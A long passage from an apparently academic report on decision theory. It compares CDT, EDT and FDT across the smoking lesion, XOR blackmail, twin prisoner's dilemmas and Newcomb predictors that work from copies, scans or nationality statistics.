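CDT and FDT both recommend smoking. Smoking has a smaller advantage under FDT because the functional decision theorist supposes a change in F₁, which affects her act only if she has the lesion, whereas the causal decision theorist supposes that her body smokes whether or not she has the lesion. To evaluate refraining, the functional decision theorist also has to suppose something impossible, that F₁ is "refrain". But the only arrow from F₁ leads to her act, so she does not have to ask what a predictor would do if a truth of logic were false.

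The case therefore serves as a control. CDT and FDT agree here, even though the correlation between act and outcome is as strong as in Newcomb's problem and the agent knows as much logic as before. Logical omniscience did not produce this agreement, because q cancels out of the comparison and the two theories therefore also agreed when q was unknown.

### The tickle defence

Some evidential decision theorists argue that EDT, properly understood, also recommends smoking. They use the term "tickle" for a reliable signal of the underlying condition that the agent notices before she acts (Huttegger, 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). Suppose the lesion causes a craving and the agent feels it. She then knows she has the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence about her health. She expects $11,000 from smoking and $10,000 from refraining, so she smokes.

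Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a signal of this kind, which he called a metatickle. A common cause can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the best act. If she knows what she believes and wants, she learns nothing more about the common cause from her act.

The tickle defence requires the agent to know her own desires, which she cannot learn from logic alone. A logically omniscient agent knows that anyone who values smoking at $1,000 will smoke and that anyone who values it at −$1 will not, but she has to observe herself to find out which value is hers. Someone who is poor at arithmetic but notices her craving can use the defence. Stalnaker had already ruled the defence out in his example by stipulating that the man has no independent way to discover his temperament.

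Skyrms found a further difficulty, which Huttegger sets out for Newcomb's problem. An evidential decision theorist deliberates by becoming more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better. Skyrms assumes that her act is weaker evidence about what is in the box as she becomes more certain of her choice. While she is undecided, the evidence is strong, so she moves towards taking one box. As she approaches certainty, the evidence weakens until it no longer outweighs the $1,000 she would leave behind. With the usual amounts, this happens when taking one box raises the probability of a full box by 0.001. She gets stuck there and never fully decides, although she is nearly sure that she will take one box.

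Huttegger removes the difficulty by dropping the assumption that the link disappears only when the agent is certain what she will do. In the revised model, the link weakens throughout deliberation, because she keeps learning about her own attitudes, and it does not return after it disappears. She then values two boxes at $1,000 more than one and ends up certain to take both. Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective. If we rename the variables again, the same agent smokes. The defence brings EDT into line with CDT in both problems, so of the three theories only FDT recommends both smoking and taking one box.

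### Whether the correlation could be true

Eells also objected that the smoking lesion looks contrived when spelled out, because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree and, although they reject EDT, add a complaint on its behalf. If an evidential decision theorist lives among people who also follow EDT, none of them smokes, so smoking and the lesion are not correlated and her belief that they are is false. To make it true, we would have to place her among people who decide by some other method, and keep her ignorant of this.

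The complaint does not affect the comparison between CDT and FDT. Among followers of either theory, people with the lesion smoke and people without it don't, so the correlation is real. An agent who knows all of logic can work this out.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the case, and *Smoking Lesion*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, calls it "needlessly confusing". Yudkowsky and Soares propose replacing it with XOR blackmail, which they take from Soares and Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things holds: the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not pay.

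If she has received the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, and refusing would prove that she does. An evidential decision theorist pays $1,000 to avoid the news of a $1,000,000 loss. She pays even if she knows herself perfectly, so the tickle defence does not help her. A causal decision theorist refuses, since paying cannot remove termites. A functional decision theorist also refuses. Let t be the chance of termites, and suppose that the predictor makes no mistakes. If her function outputs "pay", the letter arrives only when there are no termites, and she loses $1,000 with probability 1 − t. If it outputs "refuse", she never pays. The chance of termites is t in both cases, so refusing is better by (1 − t) × $1,000. CDT and FDT therefore agree even though the case contains a predictor, because the prediction determines only whether the letter arrives.

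### Robots that do not know what they like

Demski is not satisfied with XOR blackmail as an argument against EDT, because an evidential decision theorist who chose her policy in advance would refuse to pay. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, he instead tries to repair the smoking lesion so that the correlation holds among followers of EDT. The agents are robots with two modules. One holds the robot's model of the world but no information about what the robot wants. The other combines this model with the robot's preferences to choose an act, and the first module cannot observe this process.

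Half of the robots, the smoke-lovers, gain 10 units of utility from smoking, and the other half lose 1. Every robot loses 100 if destroyed. A hunter has a list of all the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on the list, whether or not the robot smokes. No robot can see the list.

Suppose the robots follow EDT, but each acts at random with a small probability ε. If smoke-lovers smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence that the hunter was coming, and they would want to smoke. If they always smoked, it would be nearly conclusive evidence, and they would want to abstain. They therefore settle at a rate of smoking slightly above ε. A commenter worked out the rate for any mix of robots, and with equal numbers it is 1.5ε. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, compared with about 50% for one that abstains. The extra 10 percentage points lower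 expected utility by 10 units, which is exactly what a smoke-lover gains from smoking.

A smoke-lover that follows CDT smokes and gains 10 units without increasing its danger. Choosing a policy in advance does not help the EDT robots, because smoking would not look harmless from any earlier, less informed standpoint. Demski suggests more generally that EDT and CDT would agree if agents could condition on every input to their decisions, and that when agents cannot, EDT goes wrong and CDT corrects the error by cutting the links that the missing information would have screened off. He concedes that the robots are badly designed and that the result may depend on exactly what they don't know.

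Another commenter turned the example against CDT by changing the payoffs. A smoke-lover now gains 10 from smoking if the hunter destroys it and loses 90 if it survives, because smoking makes it ill afterwards. The other robots lose 100 from smoking in any case. Abstaining is worth 0 to everyone, and no robot minds being destroyed. A smoke-lover that follows CDT thinks it has an even chance of being on the list:

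Smoke: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

A smoke-lover that follows CDT abstains, although every smoke-lover is in fact on the list and would gain 10 by smoking. One that follows EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly on the list. It expects about 10 from smoking, so it smokes. A third commenter defended CDT by comparing the robot to someone deciding whether to pick up a sword that rewards good people and torments evil ones. The commenter argued that a person who cannot tell whether she is good or evil, and has no feelings to guide her, would be wise to leave the sword alone.

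If we apply Yudkowsky and Soares's two-function model to this variant, FDT disagrees with CDT. A smoke-lover that follows FDT intervenes on the smoke-lovers' function, which controls its act only if it is a smoke-lover. If it is not, it abstains whatever that function outputs.

Smoke: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

So it smokes. CDT and FDT now recommend different actions to a robot that may know every logical truth, even though no predictor is involved. They differ, again, because they intervene in different places. A causal decision theorist could reach FDT's answer by imagining a physical change to the decision module in smoke-lovers instead of a change in what its own body does.

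### Imposing a theory on everyone

The population objection raises the question of whose behaviour should count when we judge a decision theory. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, answers it by taking the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow one theory, perhaps through education. Each theory is then scored by the average utility that would result. Sjölander's causal model includes the agent's decision theory as a variable, alongside her beliefs, the lesion, smoking, cancer and utility, so imposing a theory on the population is an ordinary intervention on that variable.

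The paper introduces "personal decision theory", under which an agent chooses the act that would give her the most utility. This sounds like CDT, but Sjölander defines CDT as choosing the act that would be best on average if everyone performed it. Suppose half the population has the lesion, with Yudkowsky and Soares's preferences. Under CDT so defined, everyone smokes, for an average gain of $499.50. Under personal decision theory, only the people who enjoy smoking smoke, and the average gain is $500. Under EDT, nobody smokes, and the gain is zero. The cancer rate is the same in all three cases. Yudkowsky and Soares's causal and functional decision theorists each use their own preferences, so they would also average $500.

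Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory, assuming that agents have correct beliefs of the kind their theory requires and that a decision theory affects people's utility only through their acts. Given these assumptions, the result is not surprising, because a follower of personal decision theory must know exactly what each act would bring her. In the smoking lesion, she would know whether she was going to get cancer. That knowledge goes far beyond logical omniscience and removes the ignorance that makes the problem hard.

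In Newcomb's problem, the second assumption fails if the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows. Sjölander shows that the best theory then depends on how much the probability of a two-boxing prediction rises when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. With the usual amounts, one-boxing theories score higher if the increase exceeds $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.001. In the smoking lesion, imposing a theory does not change anyone's chance of cancer, so nothing offsets the pleasure of smoking. The score thus extends the test with binding commitments to a whole population. It favors agents who smoke and take one box, and its definition does not mention logical dependence.

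### Verdicts under the five suppositions

We can compare the five ways of supposing a different choice in both problems. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion replaces Friday's brain state as the common cause. The amounts are for an agent who has the lesion and knows all of logic but does not know her own desires.

| What the agent does | Chance of cancer | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem |
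|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenes on the act | same | smoke, by $1,000 | two boxes |
| Intervenes on her disposition when she chooses | same | smoke, by $1,000 | two boxes |
| Intervenes on the common cause | different | refrain, by $979,000 | one box |
| Intervenes on the output of her decision function | same | smoke, by p × $1,000 | one box |
| Conditions on the act | different | refrain, by $979,000 | one box |

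Only the intervention on the output leads her both to smoke and to take one box. But she can reach the same two answers without supposing anything impossible, by imagining that she had a different decision rule from early on and holding the lesion fixed. The predictor would then have detected the different rule, but her chance of cancer would have been the same.

This also shows that "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act", Schwarz's alternative to the impossible supposition, needs to specify what being a different kind of agent includes. The agent should refrain from smoking if it includes not having the lesion, but she should smoke if it includes only a different way of deciding.

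## Physical twins

In the smoking lesion problem, a common cause links an agent's choice to her health. A common cause can also link her choice to another person's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares begin their paper with a case of this kind, a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are:

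| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As in Soares and Fallenstein's dilemma between identical agents, a causal decision theorist defects and a functional decision theorist cooperates. An evidential decision theorist also cooperates, because learning that she had cooperated would be good news. Two causal decision theorists therefore get $1,000 each, while two functional decision theorists get $1,000,000 each.

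### Two Newcomb problems side by side

The twins' dilemma has the same four payoffs as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two problems differ only in inessential details. In his version, two separated prisoners may each take a transparent box containing $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves her box. Each prisoner can take a sure thousand, and may also receive a million that nothing she does can affect. The same is true in Newcomb's problem, except that the million depends on a prediction instead of on another prisoner.

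Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction, if the million depends on a process that someone could have used to predict the choice. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus, and it need not be very accurate. The most available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

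Lewis would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", even if they were certain to choose alike, because the other prisoner will or won't defect regardless of what he does. This reason does not depend on how much either prisoner can calculate. Philosophers were disagreeing about duplicates decades before FDT, without mentioning unfinished calculations.

### The duplicate who throws the same stone

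Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, takes the opposite side. He imagines a symmetrical, deterministic universe in which what looks like his reflection in a gigantic mirror is actually his double. When he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws a stone at another bird. Leslie accepts that he does not cause the second throw, since the double's own hand accelerates the second stone. But he can make certain that it happens by throwing a stone himself, which he calls quasi-causing it. He thinks quasi-causing is just as good as causation for getting things done, so that someone who wants a chicken's neck wrung in the other half of the universe only has to wring one in this half.

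Leslie then considers a prisoner's dilemma against a computer replica of the agent, and recommends cooperating. He answers the argument for defecting by replacing the replica with an actor who tries to imitate the agent and nearly always succeeds. A table of the four outcomes would still seem to favour defecting, although the agent's choice now nearly always causes the actor's. So Leslie is right that the table alone cannot show that the other player's choice is independent of the agent's. But a causal decision theorist can still treat the two cases differently, because the agent influences the actor but not the replica. Leslie also needs the claim that an agent should count what she ensures without causing it, which Lewis denies.

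Leslie links the two throws through symmetry and determinism, which are contingent facts about the universe, and does not appeal to a shared algorithm. His argument would also apply to someone who knew every logical truth but did not yet know what they were about to do.

### Duplicates who know all the logic

A simple model can test this. The model and its figures are new to this report, but they use an idea from Levinstein and Soares. In a case called Murder Lesion, a brain lesion affects both whether people can bring themselves to shoot a despot and whether they hit him. Levinstein and Soares point out that the lesion can affect which procedure controls the body, but not what a fixed function outputs. In the model, 20% of people have the lesion. Shooting is worth −30 to an agent with the lesion and 10 to an agent without it, so its average value is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. In one version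 of the case, FDT controls the agent with probability 1 − y, and otherwise she shoots or abstains automatically. The output "shoot" is then worth (1 − y) × 2, so FDT recommends shooting.

Twins can share a physical state that works in the same way. Suppose a technician makes two duplicates from one template, which was in one of two states. In the first, both duplicates run program A, which cooperates. In the second, both run program B, which defects. Each twin knows every logical truth, including what A and B do, but not which state the template was in. She gives the first state probability c.

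A causal decision theorist holds her twin's choice fixed:

Cooperate: c × $1,000,000

Defect: c × $1,001,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000 = c × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever c is. An evidential decision theorist would learn the state of the template from her own act, so she compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and she cooperates.

A functional decision theorist intervenes on F, the output of A. If A controls both twins, she compares the $1,000,000 she gets when both cooperate to the $1,000 she gets when both defect. If B controls them, both defect regardless of F, and she gets $1,000.

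F = cooperate: c × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000

F = defect: c × $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000 = $1,000

Cooperating is better by c × $999,000. The only probability in these calculations is c, which measures empirical uncertainty about the template. CDT and FDT therefore still disagree without any logical uncertainty, provided the functional decision theorist can suppose that A defects.

The model does not specify which decision theory the twins follow. If they knew that they both followed CDT, they would know that both would defect. Under CDT, cooperating would then be worth $0 and defecting $1,000, so defecting would still be the better choice. If they knew that they both followed FDT, they would know that both would cooperate, since under FDT cooperating would be worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. Knowing more about themselves changes what the twins expect to receive, but the two theories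 still recommend different actions.

Schwarz describes another way to get cooperation, by changing what the agent wants. If she cares about her twin's payoff as much as her own, then under CDT she should cooperate. With the payoffs above, cooperating costs her $1,000 and gives her twin $1,000,000, so their combined payoff is $999,000 higher whatever the twin does. But she would do the same for a stranger whose choice had no connection with hers, and, as Schwarz notes, she would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Her concern for others changes the dilemma, so it does not settle what a selfish agent should do.

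### Twins that sometimes differ

Real people are at best imperfect twins. Suppose the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability r, whichever choice the agent makes. An evidential decision theorist calculates:

Cooperate: r × $1,000,000

Defect: r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000

She cooperates if r × $2,000,000 is greater than $1,001,000, that is, if r is greater than 0.5005. Lewis's general formula for this threshold is (1 + s)/2, where s is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001. Leslie considers a prisoner who, by defecting against a cooperator, gains only one extra minute of freedom on top of a million minutes. The threshold then falls to 0.5000005.

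Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if Newcomb's predictor were right only 60% of the time. Leslie says he would take only one. At that accuracy, the evidential expected values are $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two. CDT recommends taking both boxes at any accuracy, because its comparison of the two choices does not depend on how accurate the predictor is.

Under FDT, the right choice depends on why the players' choices match. Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor who looks only at people's eyes, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes. A blue-eyed functional decision theorist takes both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on her algorithm. In a similar prisoner's dilemma, suppose the other player cooperates with brown-eyed people and defects against blue-eyed ones. Half of people have each eye colour, 99% of brown-eyed people cooperate,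 and 99% of blue-eyed people defect. The agent has never seen her own eyes. Her choice will match the other player's with probability 0.99, so an evidential decision theorist expects $990,000 from cooperating and $11,000 from defecting. A functional decision theorist defects, because a different output would not change the colour of her eyes. She would still defect if the match were perfect, so FDT has no threshold probability above which a merely statistical match justifies cooperating.

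FDT recommends cooperating only if the probability that the other player is a copy exceeds a threshold. Suppose the other player runs the agent's program with probability q and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Cooperating gains $999,000 if the other player is a copy and loses $1,000 if not, so it is better when q × $999,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000, or q > 0.001. At that threshold, the players make the same choice with probability q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5005. EDT has the same threshold here because copying is the only source of the correlation.

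For one act to quasi-cause another, Leslie also requires that the agents act alike from similar natures. If one person swallows twenty aspirins as a cure and another swallows twenty to kill himself, neither quasi-causes the other's act. But Leslie sees no important difference between a computer that fails to match the agent 8% of the time because of an irregular power supply and one that fails as often because its model of her is crude.

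These two computers can differ for a logically omniscient agent. If she knows her own program and the crude model's program, and both are deterministic, she can work out whether they agree on this occasion. The 8% was logical uncertainty, so it disappears. She remains uncertain about faults in the electricity supply, because she cannot deduce by logic alone when the voltage will drop.

The agent cannot infer that the crude model's output depends on hers just from knowing that the two agree, because the model might agree only by luck. Levinstein and Soares want FDT to cover a twin who runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, but they concede that they have no full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough.

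### The five suppositions

In the template model, the common cause is the template's state, and an agent's disposition is the program in her own brain when she chooses. The table compares the verdicts with those for the smoking lesion, where p is the agent's probability of having the lesion.

| What the agent does | Twin's choice | Twin dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenes on the act | same | defect, by $1,000 | smoke, by $1,000 |
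| Intervenes on her disposition when she chooses | same | defect, by $1,000 | smoke, by $1,000 |
| Intervenes on the common cause | different | cooperate, by $999,000 | refrain, by $979,000 |
| Intervenes on the output of her decision function | different | cooperate, by c × $999,000 | smoke, by p × $1,000 |
| Conditions on the act | different | cooperate, by $999,000 | refrain, by $979,000 |

If the agent imagines that her program changed after the technician made the duplicates, her twin still runs the old one, so she has the same reason to defect as an agent who imagines a different act. If she imagines that the template was different, her twin changes too, and cooperating is better. But if she reasons the same way about the smoking lesion, she imagines that she never had it, and refrains from smoking.

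A single case can include both a twin and a lesion. Suppose the template state that installs A also gives both twins a disease, which costs each the equivalent of $2,000,000, and the other state does not. An agent who intervenes on the template, or who conditions on her act, now compares $1,000,000 − $2,000,000 = −$1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, so she defects. An agent who intervenes on her act or her own disposition still defects, to gain $1,000. Only intervening on F favours cooperating, still by c × $999,000, because a different output would change the twin's choice but not the chance of disease.

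Leslie makes a similar distinction without mentioning functions. He says that if the same genes inclined identical twins to smoke and also caused a disease, one twin's smoking could quasi-cause the other's smoking but not the other's disease. Quasi-causation extends to behaviour with similar causes, not to the causes themselves. This gives the answer FDT's defenders want. But in the template model the common cause fully determines both choices, so the agent has to say what would have been different in the template if both twins had chosen differently.

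### Changing only the decision rule

She could imagine that the technician had put a different program in the template and left everything else alone, including whatever causes the disease. Both twins would then run the new program, and their chance of disease would not change. This supposition is entirely contingent, since the technician could have done it, and it favours cooperating even in the combined case. If she imagines having had a different decision rule from early on, she likewise smokes and takes one box. A contingent supposition can therefore produce FDT's verdicts in all these cases, but only because the twins came from one template.

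Fisher's theory suggests the same conclusion. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* places the critical point for a prisoner's dilemma between psychologically similar people before the events of the story, as it does for Newcomb's problem. If the critical point also comes before the duplication, a cooperative disposition in the original produces two cooperators, but if it comes afterwards, changing one twin's disposition does not affect the other's.

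In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn extends his case for one-boxing to the prisoner's dilemma. He introduces equilibria in which the players' acts can be probabilistically dependent. Joint cooperation is the Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other such equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. His treatment of smoking suggests how his causal test would apply to duplicates. Spohn holds that a gene for smoking must lie behind the decision, and he advises the gene's carrier to smoke. If the original decided to cooperate before the technician duplicated her, her decision is a common cause of both twins' acts, as in his account of Newcomb's problem. If each twin first decides after the duplication, the template lies behind both decisions, as the gene does, and on that test alone the twins would defect.

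Spohn also considers a variant of the smoking problem in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, whether or not the person smokes. He says a rational person would then neither have the desire nor smoke. He can say this because what he calls a decision includes the desires behind it. FDT treats desires as an input to the decision function, so changing the output would not change the desire or the cancer. Under FDT, someone who already had the desire should therefore smoke. Spohn's approach matches FDT in the ordinary lesion case but not in this variant.

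### Twins with no common origin

The supposition about the technician fails if the duplicates have no common origin. Suppose a machine on the far side of the universe also runs program A because engineers there happened to write it too. If the agent imagines that her own makers had installed B, the distant machine still runs A in that scenario, so she defects. A functional decision theorist, however, cooperates with that machine.

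She can reach this verdict without supposing that a truth of logic is false if she imagines that every system that actually runs A had run B instead. Each of those systems could have run B, and A would still cooperate wherever it ran. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to imagining a different decision function does not apply to twins if she imagines the replacement in every copy. It does not apply to a simulation either, since the predictor could have simulated B. If the predictor had proved a theorem about A without running it, she would have to imagine that the predictor had proved one about B.

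This supposition also distinguishes a twin from a lesion. The twin runs A, so its program changes, while the lesion runs no program and stays as it is. But the agent is now using FDT's own account of dependence to decide what to change. She needs the idea of a shared function to pick out the distant machine, even though she never supposes that the function has a different output.

A logically omniscient causal decision theorist could pick out the same copies. She would still ask why an agent should imagine a change in a distant machine it cannot affect. The answer does not depend on any logical truth she has yet to learn.

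## Predictors that work from physical evidence

A predictor in Newcomb's problem could work from the agent's habits, upbringing and reputation, as people do when they predict one another. It would not need a twin or a simulation that repeats the agent's reasoning. The predictor's method can reverse FDT's advice, but it makes no difference to CDT's as long as the agent cannot influence the prediction.

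### Three methods with the same accuracy

Suppose three predictors are each right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take two. They use different methods:

- The copier runs a copy of the agent's program and sees what it does. The 1% of errors are slips in filling the box.
- The scanner examines the physical state of her brain that lies behind her choice.
- The pollster knows only which nation she comes from.

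The pollster comes from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Suppose half the population is Scottish and half is English, 99% of Scots take one box, and 99% of the English take both. A pollster who predicts from nationality is then right 99% of the time. The agent knows every logical truth, but she does not know which program she runs or what the scanner found. She also does not know whether she is Scottish or English, because she grew up in an orphanage abroad.

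A causal decision theorist takes both boxes against all three predictors, because box B is already full or empty. This ignores, for now, the chance that she is herself the copier's copy. An evidential decision theorist takes only box B against all three. Her choice is equally good evidence about the box's contents in each case, so her expected payoffs are the usual $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

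She would choose differently with the pollster if she found her birth certificate. She would then be certain whether the box was full, so she would take both boxes, getting $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if she was Scottish, or $1,000 instead of nothing if she was English. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes the general point that someone who knows her category, and how the predictor treats it, learns nothing more about the box from her own choice. He criticises a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Nearly all her classmates favour two boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the box is empty.

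An evidential decision theorist who has not yet found the certificate would rather not see it, even for free. She knows that after seeing it she would take both boxes whatever it said, which is worth ½ × $1,001,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $501,000 on average, well below $990,000. John Pollock used a similar case, with a genetic test in place of the certificate, to argue for two-boxing. He reasoned that if taking both boxes is right whatever the test would show, it is also right without the test. Ahmed answers that the agent faces a different problem once she has the result, because her act is no longer a sign of what is in the box. Neither side appeals to the agent's ignorance of logic, and she could not deduce what the certificate says from logic alone.

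A functional decision theorist has to ask how the predictor made its prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares allow it to use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, as long as it works out the agent's behaviour from an accurate representation of her. The copier clearly meets this condition. The scanner meets it if it reads her program from the scan and works out what that program does. If the scanner only checks for a gene that is common among one-boxers, the link between its prediction and her choice is what Yudkowsky and Soares call "merely statistical", like the link between smoking and cancer in the lesion case.

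| How the predictor works | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a copy of her program | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Reads her program from a scan and works out its output | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Scans for a gene that goes with one-boxing | two boxes | one box | two boxes |
| Knows only her nationality | two boxes | one box | two boxes |

FDT sides with CDT in the bottom two rows, because a different output would not change the chance that the box is full.

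### Whether FDT takes two boxes too often

MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people belong in the bottom rows. A predictor might know how the agent chose in the past, or might have painted the transparent box her favourite colour so that she would struggle to leave it behind. EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. FDT would therefore recommend taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

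In reply, Demski questions whether one-boxing is right when the predictor's method is so crude. He also distinguishes problems in which the act is evidence about the prediction from problems in which the prediction depends on the agent's function. FDT's defenders want to take one box only in the second kind. MacAskill thinks that answering this way concedes too much, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

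A 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky, which Neal discusses, gives MacAskill some support. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from the pattern of their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took only one box. No such program existed. But the stakes were around a dollar and the participants probably spent little time thinking, so the result is better evidence of first impressions than of considered judgments.

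FDT's defenders can give a better answer using their own argument from utility. Two Scots who face the pollster both find box B full, and the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. This isn't true of two people who run the same program and face the copier, because a program that takes both boxes nearly always finds box B empty. Comparing how much people win therefore supports one-boxing against the copier, where one-boxers end up rich, but comparing people within each nation supports two-boxing against the pollster. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed pragmatic FDT, similarly says that a Scot who takes one box has mistaken the pollster for a cleverer predictor. If Scots realised this and began taking both boxes, the pollster's accuracy would collapse.

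Demski's other reply is that a group statistic may depend partly on the agent's function. Perhaps a tenth of Scots reason about the boxes as she does because they read a certain fairy tale as children. If her function had a different output, that tenth would choose differently too. Whether this matters depends on how the pollster uses the statistic. If the pollster fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box, her one-boxing raises that probability by 10 percentage points. This adds $100,000 to her expected winnings, more than the $1,000 she gives up. If the pollster goes with the majority, she should take both boxes, because most Scots would still be one-boxers if their share fell from 99% to 89%.

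The same reasoning applies to a scanner that keeps a file of earlier brain scans and choices, and predicts that the agent will do what people with the same scan did. If those people all ran her decision function on the same input, the file also depends on the function's output. FDT then recommends taking one box, even though the scanner has never modelled anyone's reasoning.

### A lesion that gradually becomes a predictor

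MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. He imagines a physical process S that inclines people to take one box and also puts money in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, since S is like a lesion. He then adds another agent, who looks at S, sees that it will make someone take one box, and fills the box for that reason. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders would now recommend taking one box, and asks why it should matter that an observer puts the money there. Finally, he imagines making S itself more complicated, step by step, until it is a full predictor. At some step, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice.

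By FDT's own definition, placing an observer between S and the box does not make the box's contents depend on the agent's function. An observer who follows a fixed rule, such as "fill the box whenever S is present", would act the same way whatever the function's output. The observer's act depends on the function only if the observer worked out the function's output or learned it from people who run the function. So FDT's defenders can dispute MacAskill's description of the observer, but they still have to say at which step S starts to compute the agent's function.

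Demski answers that every theory that picks the best option has such thresholds. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a small change can reverse their order. CDT's advice can also flip after a slight adjustment to the coin that decides which of two causal structures the agent will face.

This reply works if the agent is unsure whether S computes her function. The value of one-boxing then rises with her probability that it does, and she is indifferent between the options at the point where the recommended option changes, so the exact location of that point matters little. The reply is weaker if dependence is all or nothing and the agent knows whether it holds, because a single step could then change the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $979,000. An agent with limited logical knowledge might be unsure whether a complicated S computes her function, which would make the change gradual.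 A logically omniscient agent who knew how to interpret S as a program would not be unsure, so the objection to FDT is somewhat stronger in her case.

Armstrong accepts the jumps in advice and adds another. Pragmatic FDT usually recommends taking two boxes against a shrewd human who predicts by gut instinct, and one box against a true simulator. If the agent can tell whether she is inside the simulation, it recommends taking one box there and two boxes in reality. Armstrong thinks the advice should change whenever the agent gains or loses a way to benefit from a link between her decision and the prediction.

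In June 2026, a critic of FDT considered a way to avoid deciding where prediction begins, but it would turn FDT into a version of EDT. The agent would ask what she could infer about the box if she learned that her function outputs "one box". If she does not know which function she has, this requires no impossible supposition. But she would also infer that she probably carries the one-boxing gene, so she would take one box when facing the gene scanner. By the same reasoning, she would refrain from smoking in the lesion case.

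### Which function a physical system runs

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which function a brain or a computer runs, and MacAskill doubts this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the minus sign means "negative" in that country, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it, so the two machines run different algorithms. If it means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm and write the answer differently. MacAskill thinks that only our choice of interpretation makes one description correct. A predictor's simulation would then count as running the agent's algorithm on some interpretations and not on others, and FDT would give no definite advice.

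A single electronic gate shows why mathematics cannot settle which function a physical device computes. The gate's output wire is at high voltage if both input wires are, and at low voltage otherwise. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If low voltage stands for "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the gate computes "or". A logically omniscient agent knows everything about "and" and "or", including that exchanging true and false turns one into the other. Even if she has also measured every voltage, she has no reason to say that the gate computes one rather than the other, because mathematics relates functions to one another but does not determine which voltage stands for which value.

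Reversed labels need not change what the agent should do. If a foreign simulation of her prints "two" where ours prints "one", and the predictor reads the printout by the foreign convention, a different output from her function would still change what goes into the box. Pragmatic FDT relies on this point. The more serious worry is that too many physical systems match her algorithm. Most accounts of physical computation map physical states to computational ones, and MacAskill points out that many such mappings may be available at once. If part of the American economy happened to match her algorithm, she would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice.

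Demski agrees that this is a big challenge, and that a good account of computation should not imply that every physical system runs every algorithm. But he thinks we need such an account for other purposes anyway, such as saying which physical systems suffer, if suffering depends on what a system computes. He also suggests treating logical dependence as subjective, as Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem, though he concedes that less indeterminacy is still better. The need for an account of computation elsewhere gives MacAskill a reason to hope for a solution, but only if MacAskill already accepts that minds depend on computation.

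A commenter on the June 2026 essay proposed a practical test, on which two machines run the same algorithm if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. The two calculators pass, since anyone who has seen one display can get the other by changing the sign. The commenter admitted that the test works only when the programs are hard enough to run that the shortcut is worth noticing, but thought it would help an agent who has not yet worked out her own choice. It would not help a logically omniscient agent, because once she has settled which programs the machines run, she already knows both outputs. Logical uncertainty therefore gives FDT evidence here about what depends on what, as it did with the distant calculators.

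### An agent who may be the simulation

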